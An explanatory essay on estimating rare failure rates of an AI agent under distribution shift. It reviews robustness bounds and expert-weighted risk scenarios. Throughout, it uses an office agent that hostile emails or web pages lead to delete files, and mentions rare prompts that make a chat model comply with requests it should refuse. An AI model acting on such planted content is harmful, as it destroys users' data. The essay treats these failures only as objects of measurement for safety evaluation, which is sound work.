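| Kullback-Leibler, e = 0.1 | 1.6% | 1,590 | 1,200 |

For rare failures, the choice of distance and radius can matter more than the data. The highest worst-case rate is almost 150 times the lowest, although all of them use the same test results, while sampling error raised the nominal rate by a factor of only about 2.5. Making the agent ten times safer barely changes the rates in the last two rows, so a developer whose product had to meet a total variation bound would gain almost nothing by improving it.

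None of these radii is obviously unreasonable. If hostile content grows from 0.1% to 1% of tasks and replaces routine work, the shift has a likelihood ratio of 10, a chi-square distance of 0.08, a total variation distance of 0.009 and a Kullback-Leibler divergence of 0.014, so the new distribution belongs to all four sets.

But none of the sets contains the mix with 20% unfamiliar tools and 5% hostile content, which gave the upper rate of 29 in the interval approach. Three of the sets are too large in some directions and too small in others, because their worst cases are far above 29 but they leave out a mix that the evaluator considered possible.

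The high figures come from distributions that put extra weight on individual failing inputs. Under total variation, for instance, the worst case replaces 1% of all tasks with copies of the tasks on which the agent deletes something. This is only possible if some tasks reliably cause failures. If the elicitation probability were instead 0.5% for every hostile document and 0.02% for every task with unfamiliar tools, no reweighting could raise the failure rate above 500 per 100,000. The same four radii would then give worst cases of 10.8, 6.2, 6.1 and 19 per 100,000, in the order of the table.

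Which of these calculations is closer to the truth depends on how much failures cluster on particular inputs, as they did on Kim and colleagues' maths problems. The evaluator can investigate this by rerunning each of the 52 failed tasks many times. The larger figures are relevant if the same tasks keep failing, but reweighting the classes is a better guide if they fail about as often as other tasks in their class.

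### Why the distances disagree about rare events

These distances limit the likelihood ratio in different ways, and the difference matters for rare events. *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events* (Birrell, Dupuis and colleagues, 2019) points out that Kullback-Leibler divergence controls only the average of the log-likelihood ratio, while bounds for rare events require control of all its moments. A distribution Q can make a few failing inputs a thousand times more common without changing this average much, because those inputs still make up a small part of Q.

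Birrell and colleagues therefore use the Rényi divergences, a family indexed by a number α. Kullback-Leibler divergence is the case α = 1, the chi-square distance corresponds to α = 2, and the limit on the largest likelihood ratio corresponds to α approaching infinity. For a fixed radius and a small p, the worst case is roughly proportional to p^(1 − 1/α). The likelihood-ratio bound is therefore proportional to p and the chi-square bound to √p, while the Kullback-Leibler bound falls only logarithmically as p falls.

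*Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence* (Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues, 2018), an earlier paper from the same group, describes a similar problem with the standard bound on how sensitive a probability p is to a model's parameters. Relative to p, that bound grows as 1/√p, which makes it "rather useless" for rare events. The chi-square worst case has the same weakness because it exceeds the nominal rate by a factor of about √(r/p), which is 96 for the office agent.

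The likelihood ratio gives the only bound that stays in proportion to the test results, but it requires the strongest assumption. Birrell and colleagues give the example of a battery-life model fitted to 124 failure times, very few of them in the tails. If very early failures are more common than the model implies, the ratio between their true and modelled frequency can grow without limit as the failure time approaches zero, in which case no finite G is large enough. The assumption is also hard to justify when there are attackers, since someone who finds a document that makes the office agent delete files can easily make that document a million times more common.

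### Three studies of fixed models

*Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2021) was among the first papers to treat the worst-case performance of a finished model as something to estimate. The evaluator chooses which variables' distributions may change and which must stay fixed, along with a subsample size, such as 20% of the data. The method then searches for the subsample of that size on which the model does worst, while keeping the distribution of the fixed variables the same as in the full data. Searching for the worst 20% is equivalent to allowing a likelihood ratio of up to G = 5, and searching for the worst 10% is equivalent to G = 10.

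With many variables, the program can't list and sort every combination, so it trains one model to predict the expected loss for each combination and a second to find the cut-off above which the worst fraction lies. It fits these models on one part of the data, applies them to another, and adds a correction for their errors.

Subbaswamy and colleagues tested the method on a model that diagnoses sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Their data covered 278,947 emergency visits to Hospital A, and they held out 10,000 patients for the evaluation. They allowed doctors' habits in ordering a laboratory test to change but kept demographics and disease status fixed. Doctors ordered the test for 11% of patients at Hospital A and 23% at Hospital B, in the same network. In the Hospital A data, the worst subsample with a 23% ordering rate contained 39% of the patients. The model's estimated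 accuracy on that subsample was close to its actual accuracy at Hospital B, which fell within the estimate's 95% confidence interval.

This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single comparison between two similar hospitals. The researchers also used Hospital B's ordering rate to choose the size of the subsample, so they tested their estimate at a known radius. Someone evaluating a product before release would have to choose the radius without that information.

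The method also becomes less reliable as the subsample shrinks. The variance of the estimate grows with the square of G, and the fitted models may smooth over small regions of high loss, where catastrophic failures are likely to be, making the worst case look better than it is.

Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, objected that the worst subsample can be highly implausible. In their simulated example, half of the patients are sick, and doctors order a laboratory test for 73% of the sick patients and 27% of the healthy ones. A model predicts who is sick from whether the test was ordered and its result. If the subsample is smaller than 27% of the data, the worst case is a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones.

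Their alternative is to describe the possible changes with a few parameters that have a clear meaning. In the example, one parameter changes the log-odds of a test for all patients, and another adds a change for sick patients only. The evaluator looks at the worst case, decides whether it could really happen, and tightens the limits if not. The model's original accuracy was 75%. With no limits on the parameters, its worst-case accuracy was 16%, in the same unrealistic hospital as before. With a limit on the extra change for sick patients, it was 50%, in a hospital that tested nobody. When the researchers allowed only the change for all patients, and let testing fall by no more than 20%, it was 69%.

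The final figure is much more informative than the first, but most of the difference comes from human judgement about what hospitals do. Thams and colleagues warn that if the chosen shifts leave out an important change, the result can be too optimistic and create false confidence.

They also tried the method on a classifier that predicts gender from computer-generated faces. The possible shifts had 31 parameters, which controlled how often traits such as baldness and lipstick appeared in different groups. The worst shifts of a given size lowered average accuracy from 91.2% to 87.4%. One typical worst-case shift lowered accuracy more than any of 400 random shifts of the same size. At four times the size, accuracy fell by 23 percentage points.

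This experiment also showed that searching for the worst case can make a model look worse than it is. One of the two search methods, which reweighted the test data directly, estimated an average accuracy of 82.1% for the shifts it selected, but the true figure was 88.9%. A search over many shifts tends to select those where random error makes the model look bad, so its accuracy estimate is biased downward even if the estimate for each individual shift is unbiased. The other method, which approximated the loss by a quadratic function of the parameters, came closer, with an estimate of 86.3% against a true 87.4%. The office agent's evaluator has only 52 failures, so if they searched over many kinds of reweighting, they could easily mistake random variation in the sample for a weakness of the agent.

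Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, wanted bounds that work for large neural networks without any information about their internals. They used the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the two distributions' frequencies. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no inputs in common. For a radius of ρ, the bound on the failure rate is

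p + 2ρ(1 − ρ²)√(2 − ρ²) · √(p(1 − p)) + ρ²(2 − ρ²)(1 − 2p)

The evaluator needs only the nominal failure rate and a radius. Weber and colleagues also allow for sampling error, so their published bounds hold with 99% probability. They calculated these bounds for EfficientNet-B7, an image classifier, on ImageNet, which has 1,000 kinds of object. They say these were the first bounds of this type at that scale that were tight enough to be informative.

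The bounds held when tested on 100,000 random changes in the class proportions of two smaller datasets, including some with classes that were missing from the original data. There was a clear gap between the bounds and the actual error rates, partly because random changes seldom include the worst one, and partly because a Hellinger radius covers every type of shift, including many that changes in class proportions could never produce.

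The bound can also be exact. Weber and colleagues trained a classifier on coloured digits, where it learned to rely on colour, and then mixed in digits with the colours swapped. If such a classifier gets every original digit right and every swapped one wrong, the bound equals its true error rate for any mixture.

For the office agent, a Hellinger radius of 0.1 gives a worst case of 2.1%. An agent with a nominal rate of zero would still have a worst case of 2.0%, so this bound has the same limitation as total variation. The bound can be useful for an image classifier that misclassifies several percent of its inputs, but it barely depends on the test results when failures are as rare as one in 100,000.

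### When the data leave the worst case open

The methods so far assume that, with enough data from the nominal distribution, the evaluator could calculate the failure rate under any distribution in the set. *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (Kostin, Gnecco and Yang, 2025) studies cases where this is impossible.

Kostin and colleagues use a linear model in which an outcome depends on several variables through fixed but unknown coefficients, and hidden factors can affect both the variables and the outcome. Each environment, such as a laboratory or a time period, shifts the variables in some direction. If no environment in the data shifts them in a particular direction, many sets of coefficients fit the data equally well but give different losses under a new shift in that direction. Kostin and colleagues take the worst case first over the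 possible shifts and then over all the coefficients consistent with the data.

They mainly use this quantity to find better predictors. On gene-expression data, existing robust methods fell further behind as more of the test data came from new environments. But the definition applies to any fixed predictor, so an evaluator can use it too.

In the office agent's hostile trials, for example, nobody recorded whether emails or web pages caused the 50 failures. Depending on how the failures were split, the rate for either type of content could be as high as 1%. If next year's attackers may use any mix of the two, the evaluator should therefore report 1%. More trials of the same sort wouldn't lower this figure unless someone recorded the type of content.

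This kind of problem arises whenever an evaluator keeps only an overall score. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) proposes a check on whether a benchmark's overall score represents performance on its subdomains. The check requires separate results for each subdomain, which would also help the evaluator calculate worst cases.

### Can anyone justify a radius?

The main objection to all these bounds is that the radius is arbitrary. Namkoong and colleagues describe choosing a plausible radius as one of the biggest challenges in using worst-case measures. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) analyses this choice for robust training. A small radius may exclude the deployment distribution, while a large one makes the result needlessly conservative. Li, Mao and colleagues find that the radius is hard to set in a principled way without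 some information about the size or direction of the shift.

Evaluators can calibrate the radius on past shifts, which researchers have started to measure. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) compares real user prompts in 192 settings, each of which pairs training data from one time period, user group or region with evaluation data from another. However, a measured distance depends on how finely the evaluator divides the inputs. Two months of office tasks may have almost the same shares of routine work, unfamiliar tools and hostile content, so the total variation distance over these categories is near zero. But the distance between the two samples is close to 1 at the level of single documents, because hardly any document appears in both months.

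A radius calibrated on classes is therefore too small for a bound on single inputs. Calibrating on single inputs is statistically hard. *ODD* (2025) notes that people usually can't apply the theoretical bounds directly because divergences are difficult to estimate, and Weber and colleagues regard estimating the Hellinger distance from realistic data as largely an open problem.

Evaluators can use past or simulated shifts without measuring distance. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) reports experiments on language models that make decisions but may decline to answer when too uncertain. The researchers calibrated the threshold for declining on ordinary data and again on data that stood in for a shift, then applied the stricter threshold. This led to the fewest violations of the error limit, but they noticed the pattern only afterwards and want it confirmed on other shifts. The approach avoids an arbitrary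 radius but protects only against shifts that resemble the stand-in data.

Another reply is to restrict the set to shifts that people can name, as Thams and colleagues do. The office agent's evaluator might allow the odds of hostile content to rise by a factor of up to ten, with the other two classes shrinking in proportion. The worst case is then about 5.5 failures per 100,000, or about 24 with a factor of 50. The factor still needs a justification, but people who know about attacks on office software can sensibly argue about whether hostile content will become ten or 50 times more common. It is hard to imagine a similar argument about whether a Kullback-Leibler divergence should be 0.1 or 0.2.

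Namkoong and colleagues reverse the calculation. The analyst chooses the worst acceptable performance, then finds the smallest distribution shift that would lower performance to that level. They compare this to the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer, which was credible because only an unrealistically strong hidden factor could have explained it away. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) considers such measures more intuitive than bounds that require choosing a radius, the maximum size of the shift, in advance. *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (2024) extends the idea by perturbing the distribution in two ways at once.

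But this reply fails for rare yes-or-no failures if the shift can pick out single inputs. Suppose the highest acceptable rate for the office agent is 10 per 100,000. The worst-case failure rate reaches that limit at a likelihood ratio of 9.3, a total variation distance of 0.00009, a chi-square distance of 0.0007 or a Kullback-Leibler divergence of 0.00013. These numbers depend only on the limit and the nominal rate. Two agents with the same nominal rate would get the same result, even if one was far more sensitive to realistic changes in use.

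Namkoong and colleagues avoid this by using the expected error for people with given characteristics as the loss, so that only the distribution of those characteristics can shift. In one of their examples, two models that predict whether people use health care had almost the same average accuracy on data from 2015 but performed very differently in later years. In their experiments, the designs that scored as most stable on this measure performed well under real and simulated shifts.

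For the office agent, the equivalent is to let only the class shares change. If unfamiliar tools remain at 2.9% of tasks, the failure rate reaches 10 per 100,000 when hostile content makes up 1.9% of tasks, or 19 times its past share. This combines the last two replies. It seems the most useful form of the result because it requires no radius and a decision-maker can judge whether a 19-fold rise is likely. It still relies on the observed failure rates within each class.

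### Inputs that the nominal distribution lacks

If an input has zero probability under the nominal distribution, any distribution that gives it positive probability has an infinite likelihood ratio, chi-square distance and Kullback-Leibler divergence from the nominal one. Sets based on these distances therefore exclude all new inputs at any finite radius. Namkoong and colleagues acknowledge this restriction but think it matters little in practice for their measure, because they mostly study numerical losses for which the nominal distribution already covers a long, continuous range.

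That defence does not extend to rare catastrophes. If the nominal failure rate is zero, the worst case under each of these three distances is also zero, however large the radius. A new type of document that always makes the office agent delete files would not change the bound. Subbaswamy and colleagues similarly note that evaluators can't use data from an emergency department to find out how a model will perform in an intensive care unit, where events occur that never happen in an emergency department.

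The problem is worse in practice because evaluators have only a test set, not the nominal distribution. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a prompt that occurs once in a hundred million uses and makes a chat model comply with a request it should refuse. A test set of a million prompts would probably not contain it, but ten billion prompts in deployment would include it about a hundred times. Reweighting the test set can't reveal a failure that isn't in it, even if the distribution of prompts never changes.

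Total variation and Hellinger distance allow new inputs, but in the worst case all of them cause failures. A total variation radius of 0.01 allows 1% of tasks to be of an untested kind, and the bound is 1.0% if the agent fails on every one. An evaluator could get a lower bound on risk by assuming that new inputs fail at a rate of at most f. The bound is then p + d · f, provided that the only change is new tasks replacing tested ones. If new tasks are no more dangerous than the hostile content in the tests, f is 0.5% and the bound is about 6 per 100,000.

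Wasserstein distance takes into account how much new inputs differ from old ones. If each distribution is a pile of earth, the distance is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth multiplied by how far it moves. *Generative models for decision-making under distributional shift* (2026) describes the worst case as the result of moving nominal inputs to places where they do more harm, with a penalty that grows with the distance moved.

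For the office agent, the evaluator might measure distance by the number of words changed in a task. With a radius of 0.1, an adversary can change an average of 0.1 words per task. If changing ten words can turn any harmless task into a destructive one, the adversary can convert 1% of tasks, which adds about 1,000 failures per 100,000 tasks. If it takes 100 words, the adversary can convert only 0.1%.

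The evaluator has to know how many words must change before each harmless task becomes one that causes a failure. This number is difficult to find, because a search that finds no failure within ten words does not prove that there isn't one. Mathematical guarantees usually depend on a limit on how quickly the model's output can change as its input changes. Weber and colleagues note that calculating this limit exactly is computationally intractable for common types of neural network. In their comparison on small networks, two Wasserstein bounds became looser as the networks grew. The number of changed words may also be a poor measure of distance, since adding "not" to an instruction can reverse its meaning, while rewriting a whole paragraph may make no difference to what the agent does.

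To set a useful bound on failures from new inputs, an evaluator needs some information about how the system behaves on them. The evaluator can test examples of these inputs, if anyone can anticipate them, or ask people with relevant experience how common and how dangerous they are likely to become.

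## Weighting deployment scenarios by expert judgement

People who know how customers and attackers behave can give an evaluator lower and upper bounds for each class of task, but they can also describe several ways the coming year might go and say how likely each one is. The evaluator then works out the failure rate in each scenario and averages the rates, weighting each by the scenario's probability. The result is again a single number, but it accounts for possible changes in use.

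### Three scenarios for the office agent

The calculation has five steps:

1. Describe a few patterns of use in enough detail to fix the share of each class of task.
2. Work out the failure rate under each pattern.
3. Give each pattern a probability, known as its scenario weight, so that the weights add to one.
4. Multiply each failure rate by its weight and add the results.
5. Vary the weights and see how far the average moves.

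Suppose the office agent's evaluator and a few experts settle on three scenarios. In the first, use continues as before. In the second, the developer launches new tools, and tasks involving unfamiliar tools rise to 20% of the total. In the third, attackers run a campaign that raises the share of tasks with hostile content to 5%. Routine work makes up the rest in each case.

| Scenario | Unfamiliar tools | Hostile content | Failures per 100,000 tasks | Weight | Contribution |
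| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Use as before | 2.9% | 0.1% | 1.08 | 0.7 | 0.76 |
| Launch with new tools | 20% | 0.1% | 4.5 | 0.2 | 0.90 |
| Attack campaign | 2.9% | 5% | 25.6 | 0.1 | 2.56 |
| Average | | | | | 4.2 |

The campaign scenario has a tenth of the weight but contributes about 60% of the average. If the evaluator lowers its weight to 0.01 and adds the difference to "use as before", the average falls to 2.0. If they raise it to 0.3 and take the difference from "use as before", the average rises to 9.1. Moving one percentage point of weight from "use as before" to the campaign raises the average by about 0.25, while moving it to the launch changes the average by only 0.03. The evaluator should therefore spend most of the experts' time on the chance of a campaign.

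This calculation treats the scenarios as alternatives, although a launch and a campaign could happen in the same year. If they are independent, with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, there is a 2% chance of both, which would raise the failure rate to 29 per 100,000. The average is still 4.2 because unfamiliar tools and hostile content add to the failure rate separately. It would change if the agent failed more often on hostile content that arrived through an unfamiliar tool, and the evaluator has not tested that combination.

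### How AI risk models build scenarios

Published risk models for AI mostly concern deliberate misuse, and *Scalable Delphi* (2026) counts AI-enabled cyberattacks among the most developed areas. Much of this work comes from the non-profit SaferAI. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, define risk modelling as a combination of scenario building, which traces the steps from a source of danger to a harm, and risk estimation, which gives each path a likelihood and a severity. They argue that estimates alone give an incomplete account of the risks, and that scenarios can't be used to weigh one risk against another unless they include estimates.

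Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied SaferAI's method to nine types of cyberattack. They sorted possible attacks by attacker, target and technique. They then favoured combinations that had been common in the past, and dropped any that were unrealistic, unlikely to benefit from AI or nearly identical to another. The final list runs from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each scenario, the expected damage per year is

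attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The number of attackers times the number of attempts per attacker plays a similar role to the office agent's scenario weights, but it is a frequency. Phishing and espionage both happen every year, so their frequencies don't have to add to one.

To estimate an attack's chance of success, Murray and colleagues divide it into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics. They assume that the attacker must complete every step in the model, so the chance of success is the product of the chances for each step, given success in the step before. Small errors in these chances compound. For an attack with six steps, changing the estimate for each step from 50% to 60% raises the overall chance of success from 1.6% to 4.7%.

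The first set of numbers describes attacks without useful AI and comes from historical data, which an expert reviews. The second set describes attacks with AI at several capability levels. Murray and colleagues defined these levels with the benchmarks Cybench, which has 40 hacking-competition tasks, and BountyBench, which uses 40 real software vulnerabilities. For example, an expert might estimate how likely a certain kind of attacker is to break into a small company's network with a model that can solve Cybench tasks up to a given difficulty.

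SaferAI prefers attacks that were common in the past, which makes the numbers easier to find but also makes its list more likely to miss new dangers. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) starts from the AI system instead. Probabilistic risk assessment, a method from the nuclear and aerospace industries, estimates the likelihood and severity of the event sequences that could lead to an accident. In the adapted version, assessors go through the system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, what its access allows it to do, and the parts of society it could affect. They trace paths forward from the system to possible harms, and backward from harms to the features that would make them possible. For the office agent, an assessor working backward from the loss of a company's whole archive might ask whether any customer will let the agent manage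 backups.

Wisakanto and colleagues think precise probabilities cannot be estimated for events with little or no history. Their assessors instead choose bands, such as orders of magnitude, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. A workbook then combines the estimates into a report card. Bands are easier to defend than exact figures, but they produce wide ranges. Suppose the office agent's evaluator knew only that the failure rate was between 1 and 10 per 100,000 under unchanged use or after a launch, and between 10 and 100 per 100,000 during a campaign. The same weights would give an average between 1.9 and 19 per 100,000.

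Most current models also treat their factors as independent. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, says this assumption is rarely justified. For instance, if a type of attack becomes more profitable, more attackers will probably take it up. Suppose the number of attackers is equally likely to be 1,000 or 3,000, and the damage per attacker is equally likely to be $1,000 or $3,000. The expected total damage is $4 million if the two quantities are independent and $5 million if they always rise together. The chance of the worst outcome, $9 million, rises from 25% to 50%.

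Modelling these links takes many more estimates. Ten factors form 45 pairs, each of which could be correlated. A Bayesian network, which represents factors as nodes and the influences between them as arrows, can leave out the links that don't matter. But Jackson and colleagues note that the table of probabilities for each node can grow exponentially with the number of conditions it depends on. A yes-or-no factor that depends on ten yes-or-no conditions needs 1,024 probabilities, one for each combination of conditions.

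### Asking experts for numbers

SaferAI used a version of the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates, learn what the others think and then estimate again. Each expert answered every question with a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lay between the two extremes. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, then led an online discussion, after which the experts made their final estimates separately.

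Eliciting expert judgement takes a lot of work. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, of whom nine took part. The nine assessed one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, which required up to 50 estimates from each expert per round. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, SaferAI's summary of the project, gives figures of $10,000 and eight weeks for a single scenario. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented experts, and one human expert reviewed its answers.

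The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, perhaps partly because a probability can't exceed 1. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. Murray and colleagues checked whether experts with unusual views gave wider ranges, as they might if they took the disagreement as a sign that they could be wrong. The correlation between an expert's distance from the group average and the width of their range varied from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts seem to have adjusted for disagreement and others hardly at all. One expert's estimate for attackers with AI was a third of the figure for attackers without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked that figure.

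Claude's estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the estimates together compounded these differences, so the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times Claude's. The five simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the humans did, which may only mean that the characters were too similar.

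*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) found a similar contrast on a much broader question. The middle 90% of language models gave answers between 3.5% and 15.8%, while the middle 90% of 1,321 AI researchers ranged from 0% to 70%. The researchers' median was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, so an evaluator who needed a single number from this survey would get one about three times higher by using the mean.

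SaferAI's method reports means, which depend heavily on the highest estimates. For quantities, it fits a distribution with a lowest value a, a most likely value m and a highest value b, whose mean is (a + 4m + b)/6. If an expert's distribution for the number of attackers runs from 100 to 10,000 and peaks at 1,000, its mean is 2,350. For each simulation, the method picks an expert at random, with equal probability, and draws all the factors from that expert's distributions. In the results for the human experts, more than three quarters of the simulated outcomes for total risk were below the mean.

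Instead of weighting experts equally, we can give more weight to those who do well on test questions with known answers. But good answers about ordinary cyberattacks don't guarantee good judgement about a catastrophe that has never happened. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) discusses this problem for SaferAI's method in biology, where experts have no database comparable to the decades of recorded cybersecurity incidents and must reason about attacks that have not occurred. The office agent's experts are in a better position, at least if they have records of past campaigns against office software.

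The wording of a question matters too. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study of 272 experts, described each level of severity partly by a range of financial losses. The researchers raised the threshold for a catastrophic loss to $100 billion but ended the range for a severe loss at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion fits neither description.

Experts can also estimate the risk within a scenario without estimating how likely the scenario is. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity estimated the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths. Their median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models reached several hypothetical capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The Forecasting Research Institute, which reported on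 the same study, concluded that the experts were underestimating what the models could already do. Separate estimates for each scenario make such a mistake easier to correct, because a reader who knows that models have reached these capabilities can use the 1.5% estimate.

The same approach works for cyberattacks. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, experts' median probability of a worm attack causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled when they assumed that AI models able to create self-spreading malware had become widely available, though the sample was small.

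### Many narrow questions or one broad one

Dividing a risk into many factors may not give a better estimate than asking experts for the total. In the comments on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, one reader argued that experts who estimate total damage can allow for important effects that a fixed formula leaves out, such as companies improving their defences after heavy losses. The reader added that if experts agree on every narrow question but disagree about the total, they must disagree with the model that connects those questions to the total. Using the model would then hide their disagreement.

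SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that with a broad question each expert may imagine a different scenario. It cited three older studies in which more detailed questions led to better estimates, but accepted that combining the answers in its own model could lose this advantage. It has not yet checked its models against real incidents, and hopes to use both approaches and compare them.

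Dividing up the question is easier to justify for the office agent. The failure rate for each class comes from tests, so the experts only have to judge how people will use the agent. If the rates are the same in deployment, the rest of the calculation is simple addition.

### Belief and Plausibility

An expert who gives a campaign a probability of 0.1 may have strong evidence that campaigns are uncommon or may know almost nothing about them. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argues that a single probability hides this difference. It proposes that experts also report two quantities from Glenn Shafer's 1976 theory of evidence. Belief is the strength of the evidence that something will happen, and plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence that it won't.

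Lohn gives the example of a six-sided die when you have seen only three of its faces. One has a star, two are blank, and the three unseen faces could be anything. Belief in rolling a star is 1/6, because you know of one star. Plausibility is 4/6, because only two faces are certain not to have one. If asked for a probability, you might answer 1/3, the proportion of stars among the faces you have seen.

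Lohn writes an expert's view as three numbers that add to one: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). In the die example, where rolling a star stands for a catastrophe, C is 1/6, N is 2/6 and I is 3/6. Belief is C, and Plausibility is C + I. In this example, they are also the lower and upper probabilities of rolling a star, but Lohn warns that this is not always true after combining conflicting evidence.

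Separating the three numbers could show what people disagree about. In one study that Lohn cites, a group of sceptics put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.1%, while a concerned group put it at 25%. Lohn converts the three numbers to a probability with the formula C/(C + N). The sceptics' view could then be [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group's [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. Both groups would have the same Belief in catastrophe and disagree only about the evidence against it and how much they don't know. This is mathematically possible, but the reasons the two groups gave suggest that their Beliefs differed too.

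The formula gives odd results when there is no evidence on one side. Someone with slight evidence for a catastrophe, none against it and a great deal of ignorance might report [0.01, 0, 0.99], which the formula turns into a probability of 1.

### Combining two experts

Suppose one expert is 15% certain of a catastrophe and another is 20% certain. If both admit no ignorance, their views are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. Lohn combines them by multiplying each part of one view by each part of the other:

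| | Second expert: catastrophe (0.2) | Second expert: no catastrophe (0.8) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First expert: catastrophe (0.15) | 0.03 (agreement) | 0.12 (conflict) |
| First expert: no catastrophe (0.85) | 0.17 (conflict) | 0.68 (agreement) |

The total conflict is 0.29. Dempster's rule discards it and rescales the rest, so Belief is 0.03/0.71, or 0.042. Plausibility is the same because there is no ignorance. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, which gives a Belief of 0.03 and a Plausibility of 0.32.

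Dempster's rule assumes that both experts are reliable, so it discards the combinations in which they point to different outcomes. Yager's rule treats the conflict as a sign that the experts know less than they claim. Yager's rule seems more sensible for AI catastrophes, where few experts could honestly claim to have no ignorance. The choice of rule matters less if the experts or the analyst admit ignorance from the start. When Lohn treats both experts as only 30% reliable, the conflict falls to 0.026. Dempster's rule then gives a Belief of 0.078 and a Plausibility of 0.58, and Yager's gives 0.076 and 0.59.

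If the experts instead assign the remaining 85% and 80% to ignorance, both rules give a Belief of 0.32 and a Plausibility of 1. The same two percentages can therefore lead to a Belief of 0.03 or 0.32, depending on what the experts meant by the remainder, so an evaluator has to ask them.

### Are the experts independent?

If neither expert assigns any weight to ignorance, Dempster's rule combines their probabilities of catastrophe, 0.15 and 0.2, into 0.042. The result is lower than either estimate because the rule treats the experts as separate sources of evidence against a catastrophe. Bayes' theorem gives the same result if both experts started from even odds and then saw independent evidence. Their odds of 0.15/0.85 and 0.2/0.8 multiply to 0.044, which is a probability of 0.042.

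But the result depends heavily on the starting point. Suppose both experts started from a probability of 10% instead. Their answers of 15% and 20% would then mean that each had seen evidence *for* a catastrophe, and combining this evidence gives 28%. If they started from 1%, the combined probability is 81%. An evaluator who multiplies experts' opinions together therefore needs to know what probability they would have given without their separate evidence.

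Experts on AI risk have often read the same papers, in which case multiplying their opinions would count the same evidence more than once. For experts who interpret shared evidence differently, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which takes the geometric mean of their probabilities for each outcome and rescales the results to add to one. For the experts at 15% and 20%, this gives 17%. SaferAI's practice of picking one expert at a time is closer to this approach, because it averages over the experts instead of multiplying their opinions. Averaging seems right for experts who have just discussed the same question in a workshop.

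The method of combining the two experts' estimates would matter a great deal if they were estimating the chance of an attack campaign against the office agent. In the table, the launch scenario's weight stays at 0.2, and the weight of the "use as before" scenario changes to offset any change in the campaign's weight.

| Method | Weight of the campaign | Average failures per 100,000 tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
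| Dempster's rule, no ignorance | 0.042 | 2.8 |
| Yager's rule, no ignorance | 0.03 to 0.32 | 2.5 to 9.6 |
| Logarithmic pooling | 0.17 | 6.0 |
| Bayes' theorem, starting from 10% | 0.28 | 8.7 |

### The case for ordinary probabilities

Lohn acknowledges several weaknesses in the proposal. The rules for combining evidence give different answers and sometimes lead to paradoxes. Experts may be no better at judging the strength of their evidence than at judging probabilities, and they have had less practice at it. Forecasters can also check their probabilities against events. If the events they give a 10% chance happen about a tenth of the time, they are well calibrated. A Belief of 0.03 and a Plausibility of 0.32 are harder to check because they fit a wide range of frequencies.

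A probability distribution can also express some ignorance. An evaluator could say that the campaign's weight is probably between 0.01 and 0.3 and most likely about 0.1. Lohn objects that the analyst then has to choose a shape for the distribution, usually without much justification. But ignorance scores and combination rules are hard to justify too, and the table of results for the campaign shows how much they can affect the answer.

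Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities but also ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it won't. This may be both the simplest and the most useful part of the proposal, since the answers would help the office agent's evaluator decide how far to vary the campaign's weight, even without Dempster's or Yager's rule.

### Missing scenarios and false precision

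Every method of weighting scenarios depends on the list of scenarios being complete. Murray and colleagues say that entirely new kinds of AI-enabled attack would need a different approach, and that they would have to model many more scenarios to estimate total cyber risk. Wisakanto and colleagues search for hazards more systematically, but they recommend an ample safety margin for unforeseen risks.

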